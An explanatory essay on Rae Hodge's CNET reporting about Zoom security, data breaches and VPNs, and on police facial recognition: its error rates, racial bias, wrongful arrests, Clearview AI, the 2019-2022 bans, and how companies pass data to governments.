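# Rae Hodge's CNET reporting on facial recognition, police technology and surveillance

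## Rae Hodge's work at CNET

Rae Hodge is an American journalist who worked at CNET, a website for technology news and product reviews, before she became a science reporter at the online magazine Salon. According to her Salon biography page, *Rae Hodge*, she has done data-driven and investigative reporting for more than a decade, with earlier roles at CNET, the Associated Press, National Public Radio and the BBC. The page does not give her job title, dates or beat at CNET. A byline shows that she was writing for CNET about the security of video calls in April 2020.

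The wider subject is surveillance by companies and the state. A phone app can send an advertiser details of its user's location and device. Police can use facial recognition software to search a database of photographs for a face caught on a shop's camera. The software compares images of faces to assess whether they show the same person. Research on facial recognition goes back to the 1960s. It is less accurate than fingerprint or iris scanning, but it spread because it needs no contact. A camera can capture a face from across a street without the person knowing.

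### The CNET record

Hodge's article of 21 April 2020, *Zoombombing: What it is and how you can prevent it in Zoom video chat*, is a practical guide. CNET ran it in its how-to section, and the web address of a copy archived that day is worded as a tip about four Zoom security settings to change now.

Zoombombing, or breaking into other people's video meetings to shout abuse or display pornography, became common within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns. In late March 2020 intruders disrupted online classes at the University of Southern California, the FBI issued a warning on 30 March, and by 4 April New York City's schools had started to ban Zoom. The company responded by turning on passwords by default, along with waiting rooms, where the host admits each guest by hand. But later research found that most attacks began with insiders, often students in the class, who passed the meeting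 details to strangers. A password doesn't stop someone who got it from a classmate, though a waiting room can help if the host knows who belongs in the meeting.

Hodge's CNET work from the same period includes three more pieces on related subjects. *Now that everyone's using Zoom, here are some privacy risks* (2020) is a guide from 28 March. The second piece is a timeline of Zoom's security problems, which SoS-VO's *Zoom*, a notice on a website for security researchers, summarises. The third, from December 2019, lists the year's worst data breaches. Winant (2019) forwarded its text to a security mailing list as *Biggest data breaches of 2019*, and beSpacific's blog post *2019 Data Breach Hall of Shame* includes an extract and credits it to CNET. These copies omit the author's name, but other writers widely cite all three articles as Hodge's, and the opinions in them are hers. None of them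 has facial recognition or police technology as its main subject, though the data-breach list takes a position on government mass surveillance.

### Reporting a view and holding it

A reporter who writes that a civil liberties group wants a ban on facial recognition is describing the group's position and may think the ban is a terrible idea.

How much an article reveals of its author's views depends a good deal on the kind of article. A news report relays information from people and documents, so the author's judgement shows mainly in whom they called and what they put first. A guide reveals a little more, because an author who tells readers to turn off a feature must think it carries some risk. But an author can advise every reader to set a meeting password and have no opinion on whether Congress should regulate Zoom. In an argued piece, the author takes a position as their own.

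CNET's Zoom timeline is mainly reporting. Judging by SoS-VO's summary, it collects other people's findings. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, discovered that Zoom's iPhone app was sending user data to Facebook. Users reported Zoombombings, and security researchers found flaws that could let an attacker take over a microphone. Someone with almost any view of Zoom could have compiled these entries, though thinking they were worth compiling probably took some suspicion.

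In the March guide, it is harder to separate Hodge's claims from those of other journalists and Zoom itself. The clearest example is the passage on the sale of data. In its privacy policy, which Hodge quotes at length, Zoom concedes that passing personal data to advertising partners *may* fall within the very broad definition of a sale in certain states' laws. Hodge then writes that Zoom shares data with enough advertisers, in enough states, that this *would* broadly qualify as selling it. That is her interpretation rather than Zoom's admission, and it is stronger than the quotation supports, since whether a transfer counts as a sale depends on the wording of each state's statute and the guide cites none.

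Elsewhere in the guide, Hodge separates fact from opinion more clearly. Zoom then had a feature that could alert a host when a participant left the Zoom window for more than 30 seconds. In Hodge's opinion, switching windows is no sign of inattention, and she cites her own habit of taking notes, checking documents and answering quick questions on the side. The concern that a cloud recording might deliver private chat messages to an employer comes from a Mashable journalist, who said only that Zoom's wording "suggests, but doesn't clarify" this. Zoom had not answered CNET, so Hodge took the company's statement defending the Facebook transfers from Motherboard. She closes by advising readers to trim app permissions and keep antitracking software up to date, adding, "It may not help, but it can't hurt."

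Hodge's data-breach list cites Risk Based Security's count of 5,183 breaches and 7.9 billion exposed records, and IBM's figure of up to $3.92 million for the cost of an average breach. Hodge then argues in her own voice, quoting nobody in support, that careful personal habits will do about as much against a giant breach as recycling a coffee cup does against climate change. She says this will remain true until federal regulation makes data brokers and communications companies accountable and the government rolls back its mass-surveillance programmes.

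The article supports about half of this view. Its list of breaches bears out the complaint about companies. Hackers reached up to 383 million guest records at Marriott, for example, and no guest could have prevented that by choosing a better password. The demand about mass surveillance has much less support. The government cases in the text that Winant circulated, such as a database of 20.8 million Ecuadorian records and a store of more than 20 million Russian tax records, involve ordinary administrative data left unprotected, not surveillance programmes. Hodge did not make the argument that would connect them to surveillance, which is that any large store of personal data is a target, whoever keeps it and for whatever purpose.

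### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software checks whether two pictures show the same person by comparing numbers. It first finds the face in each image, then crops and straightens it. A neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule, then converts the result into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. *The problem(s) with facial recognition* (Seary, 2026), an article for a British network of citizen journalists, describes this as quantifying the characteristics of a face. That is accurate, though most of the individual numbers do not correspond to anything a person would name, such as the length of a nose. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce very different ones.

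Closeness is then a calculation. Write *a* and *b* for the two lists. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score *s* is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The manufacturer or the operator picks a threshold *t*, and the software reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*. A false match occurs when the software treats two different people as the same person. A missed match occurs when two photographs of one person score below *t*, perhaps because of bad light or because they were taken ten years apart. Raising *t* reduces false matches but increases missed ones. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some pairs of strangers look more alike than some pairs of photographs of one person.

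CaraComp's *Face Recognition iPhone* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, explains that Apple's Face ID compares a depth-based map of a face with the saved one, so a similar enough real face can pass. Early testers found twins who could unlock each other's iPhone X, and Apple said that look-alike siblings might be able to as well.

Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search: the operator submits an unknown face, and the software compares it with every face in a database. The network and the score can be exactly the same in both, but the odds are very different. Let *f* be the chance that a comparison between two strangers produces a false match. In a search of *N* strangers the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*, and the chance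 of at least one, if the comparisons are independent, is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million, a stranger who picks up a lost phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. In a search of a million strangers, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%. Clearview AI, a company that gathered photographs from social networks, news sites and other web pages, has a database of more than 40 billion facial images. At the same rate, a search of 40 billion strangers' pictures would produce about 40,000 false matches. The 40,000 figure is not an estimate of Clearview's performance, because good software has a much lower *f* at a strict threshold, and operators of large databases have good reason to set one. But a stricter threshold also causes more missed matches. A blurred still from a security camera may not score high enough to count as a match even when the right person is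 in the database.

For this reason, many police searches don't use a firm threshold. The software returns a ranked list of candidates for an examiner to review. If the person in the footage is not in the database, the software still ranks someone first, but every name on the list is wrong.

Vendors often present the similarity score as a percentage, but a score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance depends on how many people the search covered and whether the right person was among them. For example, suppose a database holds a million people, the culprit has a 50% chance of being in it, the software finds a culprit who is there 95% of the time, and *f* is one in 100,000. Each search would then return, on average, about ten innocent people and 0.475 correct matches, so fewer than one match in twenty would be correct.

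A current lawsuit depends partly on such a number. Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that police used facial recognition to identify Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, as a suspect in an attempted child abduction. According to a proposed amended complaint of 30 November 2026, other facial recognition results contradicted the match, and a search of licence plate reader data did not find Dillon's vehicles. The complaint alleges that police never presented either result to the judge who signed the arrest warrant. Facial recognition results can contradict each other because two searches may cover different databases and each product has its own network and scale, so a 93 from one is not comparable to a 93 from another. Such disagreement is still evidence that a match may be false, so if the allegation is accurate, the judge lacked relevant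 evidence when signing the warrant.

The harm from a false match depends on how people act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how false matches at a retail chain led to confrontations with customers, bans from stores and the search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. In Tennessee, a grandmother wrongly spent nearly six months in jail.

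## Police facial recognition: error, bias, civil liberties and bans

No CNET article on facial recognition or police technology has a confirmed Hodge byline. She may have written some, but an unsigned CNET piece on the subject could easily be by Alfred Ng, who was a senior reporter for cybersecurity and privacy there, according to his biography at The Markup, a news site he later joined. For example, Ng reported in February 2020 that Google and Facebook had told Clearview AI to stop collecting photographs from their sites. Campaigners, politicians and other journalists made the arguments that dominated the debate from 2019 to 2022, and there is no evidence of which of these arguments Hodge accepted.

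### Two arguments against police use

Opponents of police facial recognition tended to merge two arguments. One is that the software sometimes matches the wrong person, and does so more often for some groups than for others. Police act on these false matches, so innocent people, disproportionately Black, go to jail.

The other concern is liberty, and it would apply even if the software never made a mistake. People can attend a protest, a clinic or a mosque without giving their names, and some would stay away if they had to identify themselves. Facial recognition lets the state learn those names cheaply, from a distance and long after the event. The Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight warned in POGO (2019), a report on the technology, that government could use it to end anonymity and that the law had been slow to respond.

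An illustrative calculation separates the two. Suppose police cameras scan 50,000 faces at a parade and compare them with a list of wanted people. Ten wanted people are present and the software detects eight of them. It also raises one false alert for every 1,000 faces, which comes to about 50 false alerts. The share of alerts that are right is then

8 / (8 + 50) ≈ 14%

Officers who stopped everyone the software flagged would stop about six innocent people for each wanted one. If the false alert rate were a hundred times lower, at one per 100,000 faces, the expected number of false alerts would fall to 0.5, and about 94% of alerts would be correct.

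That improvement would answer the first argument by removing most of the errors at the parade, but the cameras would still scan the faces of the other 49,990 people. If police swapped the wanted list for a state's driving licence photographs, the software could name most of the crowd. More accurate software would give police a more complete list of names, which, if anything, strengthens the second argument.

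### How good the evidence on error is

The gap in error rates between racial groups depends on the software. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests facial recognition, found that in one-to-one comparisons many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate programs showed little difference in one-to-many searches.

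Defenders of the technology reply that the problem has been solved. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*, which draws on the work of the journalist Kashmir Hill, reports that developers mostly fixed it through further training and that differences by race, sex and age are now negligible. This is plausible for the best software working on good photographs, but police often have only a still from a shop camera, taken from above in bad light. Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That has claimed close to 100% accuracy, a figure based on mugshots. When the company announced tools to sharpen blurred faces and fill in masked ones, it acknowledged that they could cause more errors.

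Equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm either, because harm also depends on who is in the database. Suppose a group makes up 13% of a city's residents but 30% of its mugshots, and every mugshot is equally likely to produce a false match. The group then receives 30% of the false matches, and a member's risk is nearly three times that of other residents. Retraining the software can't fix this imbalance, which comes from past arrests.

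In the retail case described earlier, regulators noted higher false match rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The system was a retailer's, so the case is weak evidence about the products police buy, but it does show a gap in error rates persisting outside the laboratory.

The arrests show more clearly that harm occurred than what caused it. In a January 2024 comment to the federal government, the American Civil Liberties Union stated that every publicly known wrongful arrest from a false match had been of a Black person (ACLU, 2024). That is no longer true. The Federation of American Scientists now describes the victims as mostly non-white, and cites the Tennessee grandmother's case as a sign that wider use will expose everyone to such errors. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had accused her of bank fraud based on a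 Clearview match, although she had never been to North Dakota and there was evidence that she was shopping in Tennessee at the time.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. The known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of Clearview searches American police ran, which was more than a million in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023. But the known cases are only those that a lawyer or reporter managed to trace, and defendants can hardly challenge a software match they don't know about. When Miami police used Clearview to identify a woman at a protest in May 2020, they wrote in the arrest report only that they had found her through "investigative means", and her attorney did not know about the search.

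### Why a human check often fails

Police departments usually answer that a match is only a lead. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief in Miami, said in 2023 that his officers used Clearview about 450 times a year, that it had helped solve several murders, and that they never made an arrest on a match alone. If officers follow that rule and look for independent evidence, most false matches should only waste their time.

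The ACLU rejects police assurances about human review, with good reason. When a match is false, the examiner who reviews it is looking at a stranger the software chose because he or she resembles the culprit, and so is a witness who later sees the same face in a photo line-up. If they agree with the match, they are repeating the software's comparison rather than confirming it independently. A phone record or a receipt would be a much better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's appearance.

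Sometimes the check fails even when the pictures differ. Biometric Update's *Same debate on US cops and facial recognition* describes how police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for five days over a crime that another man had committed in Louisiana. Reid has a mole on his face that the software missed, and he weighs noticeably less than the man in the video. The complaint in Robert Dillon's case alleges that a judge never learned of contradictory search results. Torpey points to the wider problem that officers can search enormous amounts of data and largely control which results become evidence.

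Detroit has adopted a rule aimed at this failure. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match. Under the settlement, officers may not arrest someone based solely on a match or a line-up that follows directly from one, and must have other evidence connecting the person to the crime.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, defends police tools on broader grounds. ITIF's *Police Tech* (2023) lists the usual criticisms, including surveillance, misuse, racial bias and secrecy, and aims to check them against the facts. ITIF also attributes the campaigns against these tools to groups that have long opposed police technology and drew on public anger at the police. That may be true, but the campaigners' history doesn't affect whether Reid looked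 like the man in the video. ITIF is more convincing when it considers the technology's benefits. A ban that prevents a wrongful arrest may also leave a murder unsolved, and campaigners weaken their case when they omit this.

### Clearview and the fear of being identified

Clearview made concerns about civil liberties much more concrete. Older police systems mostly searched mugshots or licence photographs, whereas Clearview's database included anyone whose picture was on the open web. The company worked in near secrecy until *The New York Times* exposed it in January 2020. It gave free trials to individual officers, so some departments did not know their staff were using its software. BuzzFeed News found that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies had used the software, and that their searches included Black Lives Matter protesters and officers' friends and relatives.

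In May 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit with the ACLU by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. Government agencies could still buy access, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million in September 2025. Documents revealed in August 2026 describe federal agents using Clearview to compile photo dossiers of activists opposed to the administration's immigration policy.

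Even an accurate city-wide facial recognition system can expose people's movements to unauthorized buyers. In Moscow, which has more than 200,000 surveillance cameras, the activist Anna Kuznetsova sent photographs of herself to a black-market seller with access to the network and received a 35-page report on her movements two weeks later, according to Reason.

On its podcast *How to Fix the Internet*, the digital rights group EFF and its guest Abi Hassen, a co-founder of the Black Movement Law Project, question whether the traditional presumption that nobody has a right to privacy on a public street can survive such powerful identification tools. The presumption rests on the idea that any passing officer might recognise a person there. EFF and Hassen have a point about scale, because a camera network can search for anyone and store the results, while an officer recognises a few dozen people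 and forgets most of what they did.

The weaker premise is that people will stay away from protests. Police have used the software on protesters, but it is much harder to count the people who would have joined a march and didn't. The 2020 protests drew huge crowds months after newspapers had written about Clearview. This does not refute the premise, because those who stayed home may have been the people with the most to lose, such as immigrants without legal status. But the turnout does make it hard to say how big the effect is.

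### The bans of 2019 to 2022

People who worry only about error should want a moratorium, a legal halt that lasts until the software is good enough or lawmakers authorise it. Protecting anonymity would take limits that stay in place however good the software gets.

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban the use of facial recognition by its police and other departments, according to Mehrotra (2019) in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. The ban had little immediate effect on the police. According to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, the department had tried the technology between 2013 and 2017 and was not using it. Businesses and residents could still install it.

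One local critic, Joel Engardio of the residents' group Stop Crime SF, accepted that the technology had problems and that the city should not use it yet. He asked the city to leave open the possibility of using it later, because better software might help find missing children and people with dementia, according to Police Professional's *Police in San Francisco banned from using facial recognition technology*. The technology's errors justified the pause Engardio accepted, but supporters of an indefinite ban also needed the civil liberties argument.

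The public housing bill was narrower. Three House Democrats introduced it in July 2019 to ban facial recognition in federally funded public housing (Morris, 2019, *Proposed Federal Law Adds to the Backlash Against Facial-Recognition Technology*). Senator Cory Booker introduced a Senate version that November. EPIC's *Senator Booker Introduces Legislation Banning Face Surveillance in Public Housing* (2019) quotes him saying that the technology regularly misidentified women and people of colour, and that more research should come before any test on tenants. His argument is mainly about error, but tenants also have a strong claim on liberty grounds, because they can't avoid cameras where they live the way shoppers can avoid a store that has them.

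In August 2019, Bernie Sanders, then running for president, promised a nationwide ban on police use of facial recognition. His spokeswoman called the software "Orwellian technology", according to WTKR (2019), and objected to the loss of privacy. Under the same proposals, algorithms that influence prison sentences would only have to be free of bias. Sanders evidently thought sentencing software could be fixed but police facial recognition could not.

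The federal bill of June 2020, sponsored by Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, went furthest. *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology* (Vanian, 2020) reported its introduction the day after Williams's arrest became public. The bill covered voice and gait recognition as well as faces. Digital Trends' *Democratic lawmakers propose nationwide facial recognition ban* explains that federal agencies could not invest in these tools unless Congress authorised them, and that states and cities in violation would lose federal money. Although its title included the word "moratorium", the bill set no end date or accuracy target. Agencies would have needed Congress's approval before using the technology, whereas police can usually adopt a tool until someone forbids it.

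### What became of them

Only San Francisco's measure became law, and it did not apply to police departments elsewhere. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them since the ban, none of which produced a match.

Both housing bills died when that Congress ended in January 2021. Sanders left the presidential race in April 2020 and later co-sponsored a new version of the moratorium bill, which has not passed either. The ACLU was still asking for a federal moratorium in 2024.

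Some state and local bans did not last. California's 2019 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired after three years. Its sponsor, assembly member Phil Ting, had objected that the software could mistake innocent people, himself included, for wanted suspects. In the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology*, he says the software has since improved vastly and proposes rules for its use instead of another ban. By 2022, Biometric Update reported, New Orleans and Virginia were also reconsidering restrictions they had adopted about a year earlier. Both relaxed them that year.

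Virginia's replacement law requires software that finds the right person at least 98% of the time in federal tests. This standard mostly addresses missed matches, but false alerts are the bigger concern. The software in the parade example could find all ten wanted people and still raise 50 false alerts.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was going to ban police use of facial recognition, but a late change limited the ban to live surveillance footage, as Lazzaro (2025) reported. Such a rule protects people in a crowd from being identified as they march, but it would not have helped Reid or Williams, because police identified both from recordings.

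The United States still has no federal ban or moratorium in 2026, and the rules for police depend on the state and city. The campaign in Congress has narrowed to immigration enforcement. Early in the year, the digital rights group Fight for the Future endorsed a bill called the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. In February, Customs and Border Protection bought 15 Clearview licences for $225,000, for use in "tactical targeting", according to the contract.

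## Data collection by companies and its use by governments

Clearview gathered its photographs without asking the people in them. Most companies get personal data more easily, because customers provide it to use a product. Hodge's most detailed CNET work on such a company is her timeline, *Zoom: Every security issue uncovered in the video chat app*. CNET updated it as news broke, and one version covers 26 March to 7 May 2020.

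According to CNET, Zoom had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019, 200 million in March 2020 and 300 million in April. Someone who joins four meetings in a day counts as four participants. Zoom had to correct a blog post that called the 300 million "users", but *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), a study of the third-party apps that run inside Zoom, still gives the figure as daily active users. Even so, schools, therapists and families had suddenly begun using a product designed for offices with IT departments, and they had nobody to set it up for them.

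The timeline runs in reverse date order, which suits a developing story but mixes problems that need different remedies. Engineers can patch a flaw that lets outsiders in, but a patch doesn't stop a company from collecting data on purpose or a government from ordering the company to hand it over.

### Outsiders in meetings and accounts

Many of the timeline's entries are about break-ins or flaws that could allow them, and some sound worse than they were. A former NSA hacker found a bug that could let an attacker take over a user's microphone or webcam. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, lists it in his lecture slides as a local hijack, which means the attacker must already have a foothold on the computer. The timeline doesn't mention this requirement. It also reports that criminals were selling more than 500,000 Zoom accounts, some for less than a penny each. The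 criminals had found most of them by trying passwords stolen from other sites, so password reuse was more to blame than Zoom's code.

Zoombombing also had little to do with faulty code. Fortune (2020) attributed most attacks to users' settings and to meeting links posted publicly. But Zoom chose the default settings, which left many meetings with no protection except an ID number. Researchers built a program that guessed about 100 valid IDs an hour and collected details of nearly 2,400 unprotected meetings in a day. Zoom later hid the ID from the meeting window, because people were posting screenshots of it, and added a button for reporting intruders.

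A 2019 flaw in Zoom let any malicious website switch on a Mac user's camera. In *Security and Privacy Implications of Zoom*, Schneier says the flaw looked deliberate because Zoom had designed its software to bypass the browser's security settings. Zoom did this to save users a click when joining a meeting.

In late April 2020, a Department of Homeland Security analysis warned that foreign spies could exploit Zoom. Zoom called the analysis "heavily misinformed". The warning concerned hacking, which better software would help prevent. Tom's Guide's *Zoom security issues* reports that Zoom has since fixed or mitigated most of that spring's problems, though new ones occasionally appear.

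### What Zoom meant to collect

Zoom deliberately built attention tracking, then removed it in early April 2020. A June 2021 update of Hodge's CNET guide, *Zoom privacy risks* (2021), still warned readers about the feature in the present tense and suggested using a second device to avoid it. The update improved the passage on data sales by dropping the claim that Zoom's sharing would broadly qualify as selling data and adding the company's statement that the policy's advertising language covered only visits to its website, not meetings.

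The transfers to Facebook are harder to classify because Zoom deliberately added Facebook's code to its iPhone app, to let people log in with a Facebook account, but said it had only recently learned how much data the code collected. It removed the code within a day or so of Motherboard's report. Zoom also said the data included no personal information, only details such as the phone's model, operating system, carrier, time zone and screen size.

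That defence is weak because Zoom's list omits the unique advertising identifier that Motherboard had found the app also sent, and because the listed details can themselves help to identify a user. Consumer Reports' *VPN White Paper* (2021) describes digital fingerprinting, in which apps and websites combine characteristics such as operating system, device model and screen resolution to single out one user. Millions of people share a phone model, but far fewer also share a carrier, a time zone and the same amount of free disk space.

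Zoom's written policy allowed much more than this. In March 2020 it covered recordings, instant messages, files and whiteboards, and Consumer Reports asked whether the company could use customers' videos to target advertising or develop facial recognition. There is no evidence that Zoom did either. The company rewrote the policy at the end of the month and said its practices had not changed. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* found that excessive data requests had since become more common among apps in Zoom's marketplace, especially newer ones, so customers now have to consider the app makers' policies as well as Zoom's.

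### Encryption, and who held the keys

Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which means only the participants in a call can decrypt it, not the company carrying it. On 30 March 2020, The Intercept reported that Zoom meetings did not have this encryption, and a Zoom spokesperson conceded that users could not turn it on. Zoom encrypted calls in transit, but its servers generated the keys, so the company could decrypt the calls.

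Days later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published an analysis of the encryption. The timeline presents the result mainly as a matter of key length: Zoom used 128-bit keys for AES, a standard cipher, after promising 256-bit ones. This was a broken promise but hardly a practical danger. A 128-bit key has

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

possible values, and a computer testing a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

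Citizen Lab also found two more serious problems. Zoom's method of encryption turned identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original could survive. Android Central's *Zoom's encryption has 'serious, well-known weaknesses', according to report* describes the second problem, that the keys sometimes came from servers in China even when everyone in the meeting was in North America. The researchers concluded that Chinese law might oblige Zoom to disclose those keys. According to Citizen Lab's *FAQ on Zoom Security Issues* (2020), Zoom acknowledged that some users outside China would have connected to data centres there and said it had acted at once to prevent this.

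Zoom's April update introduced 256-bit keys and a better way of applying the cipher. This made calls harder to intercept on the network, but Zoom still held the keys, so the update didn't make it harder for a government with power over the company to access calls. In early June Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, said that free accounts would not get end-to-end encryption because the company wanted to be able to work with the FBI and local police. Zoom reversed that decision after protests and introduced end-to-end encryption for free and paying users in October. The setting is off by default, and turning it on disables cloud recording and joining by telephone. Tech Policy Press criticizes messaging apps that also leave strong encryption off by default.

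In December 2020, American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, Zoom's liaison with the Chinese authorities, with conspiring to disrupt video meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom said he had also passed some user data to those authorities, including data on fewer than ten people outside China. A security patch would not have stopped him, because his job gave him access. End-to-end encryption would have protected what people said in a meeting, but not the account details that showed who they were.

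### How regulators and courts settled the matter

New York's attorney general closed her inquiry in May 2020 after Zoom agreed to improve its security. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, settled with the company that November. The agency alleged that Zoom had misled users about end-to-end encryption since at least 2016. The settlement required a security programme with regular outside assessments and banned further misrepresentation, but imposed no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement gave users nothing.

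In 2021, Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action that combined several lawsuits over data sharing with Facebook, encryption and Zoombombing. The settlement equaled about 3% of Zoom's revenue in the year to January 2021. Paying subscribers could claim $25 or 15% of their subscription, whichever was larger, and most other users could claim $15. Earlier that year, the judge had dismissed part of the case, ruling that federal law largely shielded Zoom from liability for what intruders displayed and that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Zoom shared their own data with anyone.

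The encryption case was therefore mainly about false advertising. If Zoom had told customers from the start that it held the keys, the regulator's main complaint would not have arisen, even though Zoom would have had the same access to their calls.

### From a company to the police

American police can compel a company to hand over data, ask for it or buy it.

The rules are clearest when the government compels a company to hand over data. With a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, investigators can get a customer's name, address and some connection records, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. A company can only hand over data it has. In 2016 a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal, which could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. Microsoft, by contrast, stores recovery keys for many customers' encrypted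 Windows computers, and in 2025, after receiving a warrant, it gave the FBI the keys to three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam.

Companies may also volunteer data in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. Amazon told a senator in July 2022 that its doorbell-camera business, Ring, had given police footage on this basis 11 times that year, without a warrant or the owner's consent. The exception makes sense in a kidnapping, but the company has to judge the emergency quickly, often with only the police's account of it.

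Government agencies can also buy data without getting a judge's approval or claiming an emergency. In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained documents showing that Customs and Border Protection had bought access to domestic flight records from the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a clearing house owned by major airlines including Delta, American and United. The records came from tickets sold through travel agencies and included passengers' names, itineraries and payment details. The contract barred the agency from naming the company as its source unless a court required it. That November, after pressure from members of Congress, the company said it would close the programme. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's phone location history from a carrier, but agencies maintain that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

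### What a VPN can and cannot do

A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts a device's internet traffic and sends it through the VPN company's server. The customer's internet provider can see little beyond the connection to the VPN, and websites see the VPN's internet address instead of the customer's. VPNs were more useful when public wifi exposed much of what people did online. Most websites now encrypt their own traffic, and Consumer Reports advises in *Should You Use a VPN?* that many people don't need one.

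A VPN does not stop an app from sending data about its user to other companies. Zoom's iPhone app would have sent Facebook the same advertising identifier with or without a VPN. The VPN company can also see the traffic that the internet provider would otherwise see, so the customer has to trust the VPN company instead of the provider.

*Why you should be skeptical about a VPN's no-logs claims*, a CNET article from July 2020, is about whether to trust VPN companies that say they keep no logs. It circulates without a byline but is probably Hodge's. The article distinguishes usage logs, which record the sites a customer visits, from connection logs, which may record only when the customer connected, from what address and to which server. Even connection logs can be enough to identify someone. If a website's records show that a threat came from a VPN server at 9:14, and only one customer was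 using that server then, the connection log identifies that customer.

The article is right that outsiders cannot verify a VPN's promise to keep no logs. That July, researchers found that a free Hong Kong service, UFO VPN, had exposed a database of the logs it claimed not to keep. IPVanish had made a similar promise, but in 2016 it gave Homeland Security information that led to the arrest of a child predator. The author objects only to the lie, not to companies helping police who have proper legal authority. But if IPVanish had kept its promise, investigators might not have found him, and anyone who wants VPNs to keep no logs has to accept some cases like that.

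The article's buying advice is less convincing. The author argues that a failure to find logs does not prove there are none, but then recommends a VPN "proven to never keep logs", such as one whose servers were seized by police without yielding any. The example is ExpressVPN. Turkish authorities seized one of its servers in 2017 and found nothing useful. This is good evidence about that server at the time, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network three years later. Audits have similar limits, and many companies did without them. Consumer Reports examined 16 VPNs in 2021 and found no public audit from the previous two years for half of them.

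Hodge also suggests choosing a VPN company based outside countries that share intelligence, and using servers outside the country whose surveillance the reader wants to avoid. But the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, says a VPN's home country may offer little or no protection, because police forces cooperate across borders. For Americans, foreign servers could backfire. US agencies have much wider powers over foreign communications than over domestic ones, and they generally presume that a person whose location they don't know is a foreigner. A VPN hides its user's location. The foundation reports that six members of Congress have asked Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, to explain how VPN use affects Americans' privacy rights. It is not known how often the agencies have collected Americans' data for this reason. Using a foreign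 server is still good advice for a dissident in a country that blocks websites.

Publishers can also earn money from VPN recommendations. CNET's *Best VPN Service for 2025* discloses that CNET may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. That notice dates from after Hodge left CNET, and an article that tells readers no VPN can make them anonymous does not read like promotion.

### Why precautions cannot replace legal limits

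Hodge's guides give mostly sensible advice. Reducing an app's permissions takes little effort, and end-to-end encryption keeps the content of a conversation from the company that carries it. The company can often still see metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, and WordDisk notes that a government can compel a company to share it.

Precautions fail when someone cannot use a service without supplying the data. Even with an encrypted messaging app and an excellent VPN, an air passenger would have had to give the travel agency a name to book a flight. The passenger also could not have weighed the risk, because the contract kept the source of the buyer's data secret. A pupil whose school used Zoom could not choose another service or change Zoom's privacy policy.

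Legal limits also have gaps. A law against collecting data does not deter a criminal who steals passwords, and an American law gives little protection from a foreign intelligence service, so encryption remains useful even where the law is strict. But a limit on collection helps people who have never heard of a VPN, and it helps prevent all three harms, because nobody can steal, sell or subpoena a record that doesn't exist. Some records are useful, as the IPVanish arrest shows, which is a reason to set short retention periods for certain data instead of banning all collection.

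Lawmakers have mostly tried to restrict government purchases instead. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. Montana adopted a similar rule in 2025, but it applies only to state and local agencies, not to federal agencies such as the one that bought the flight records.
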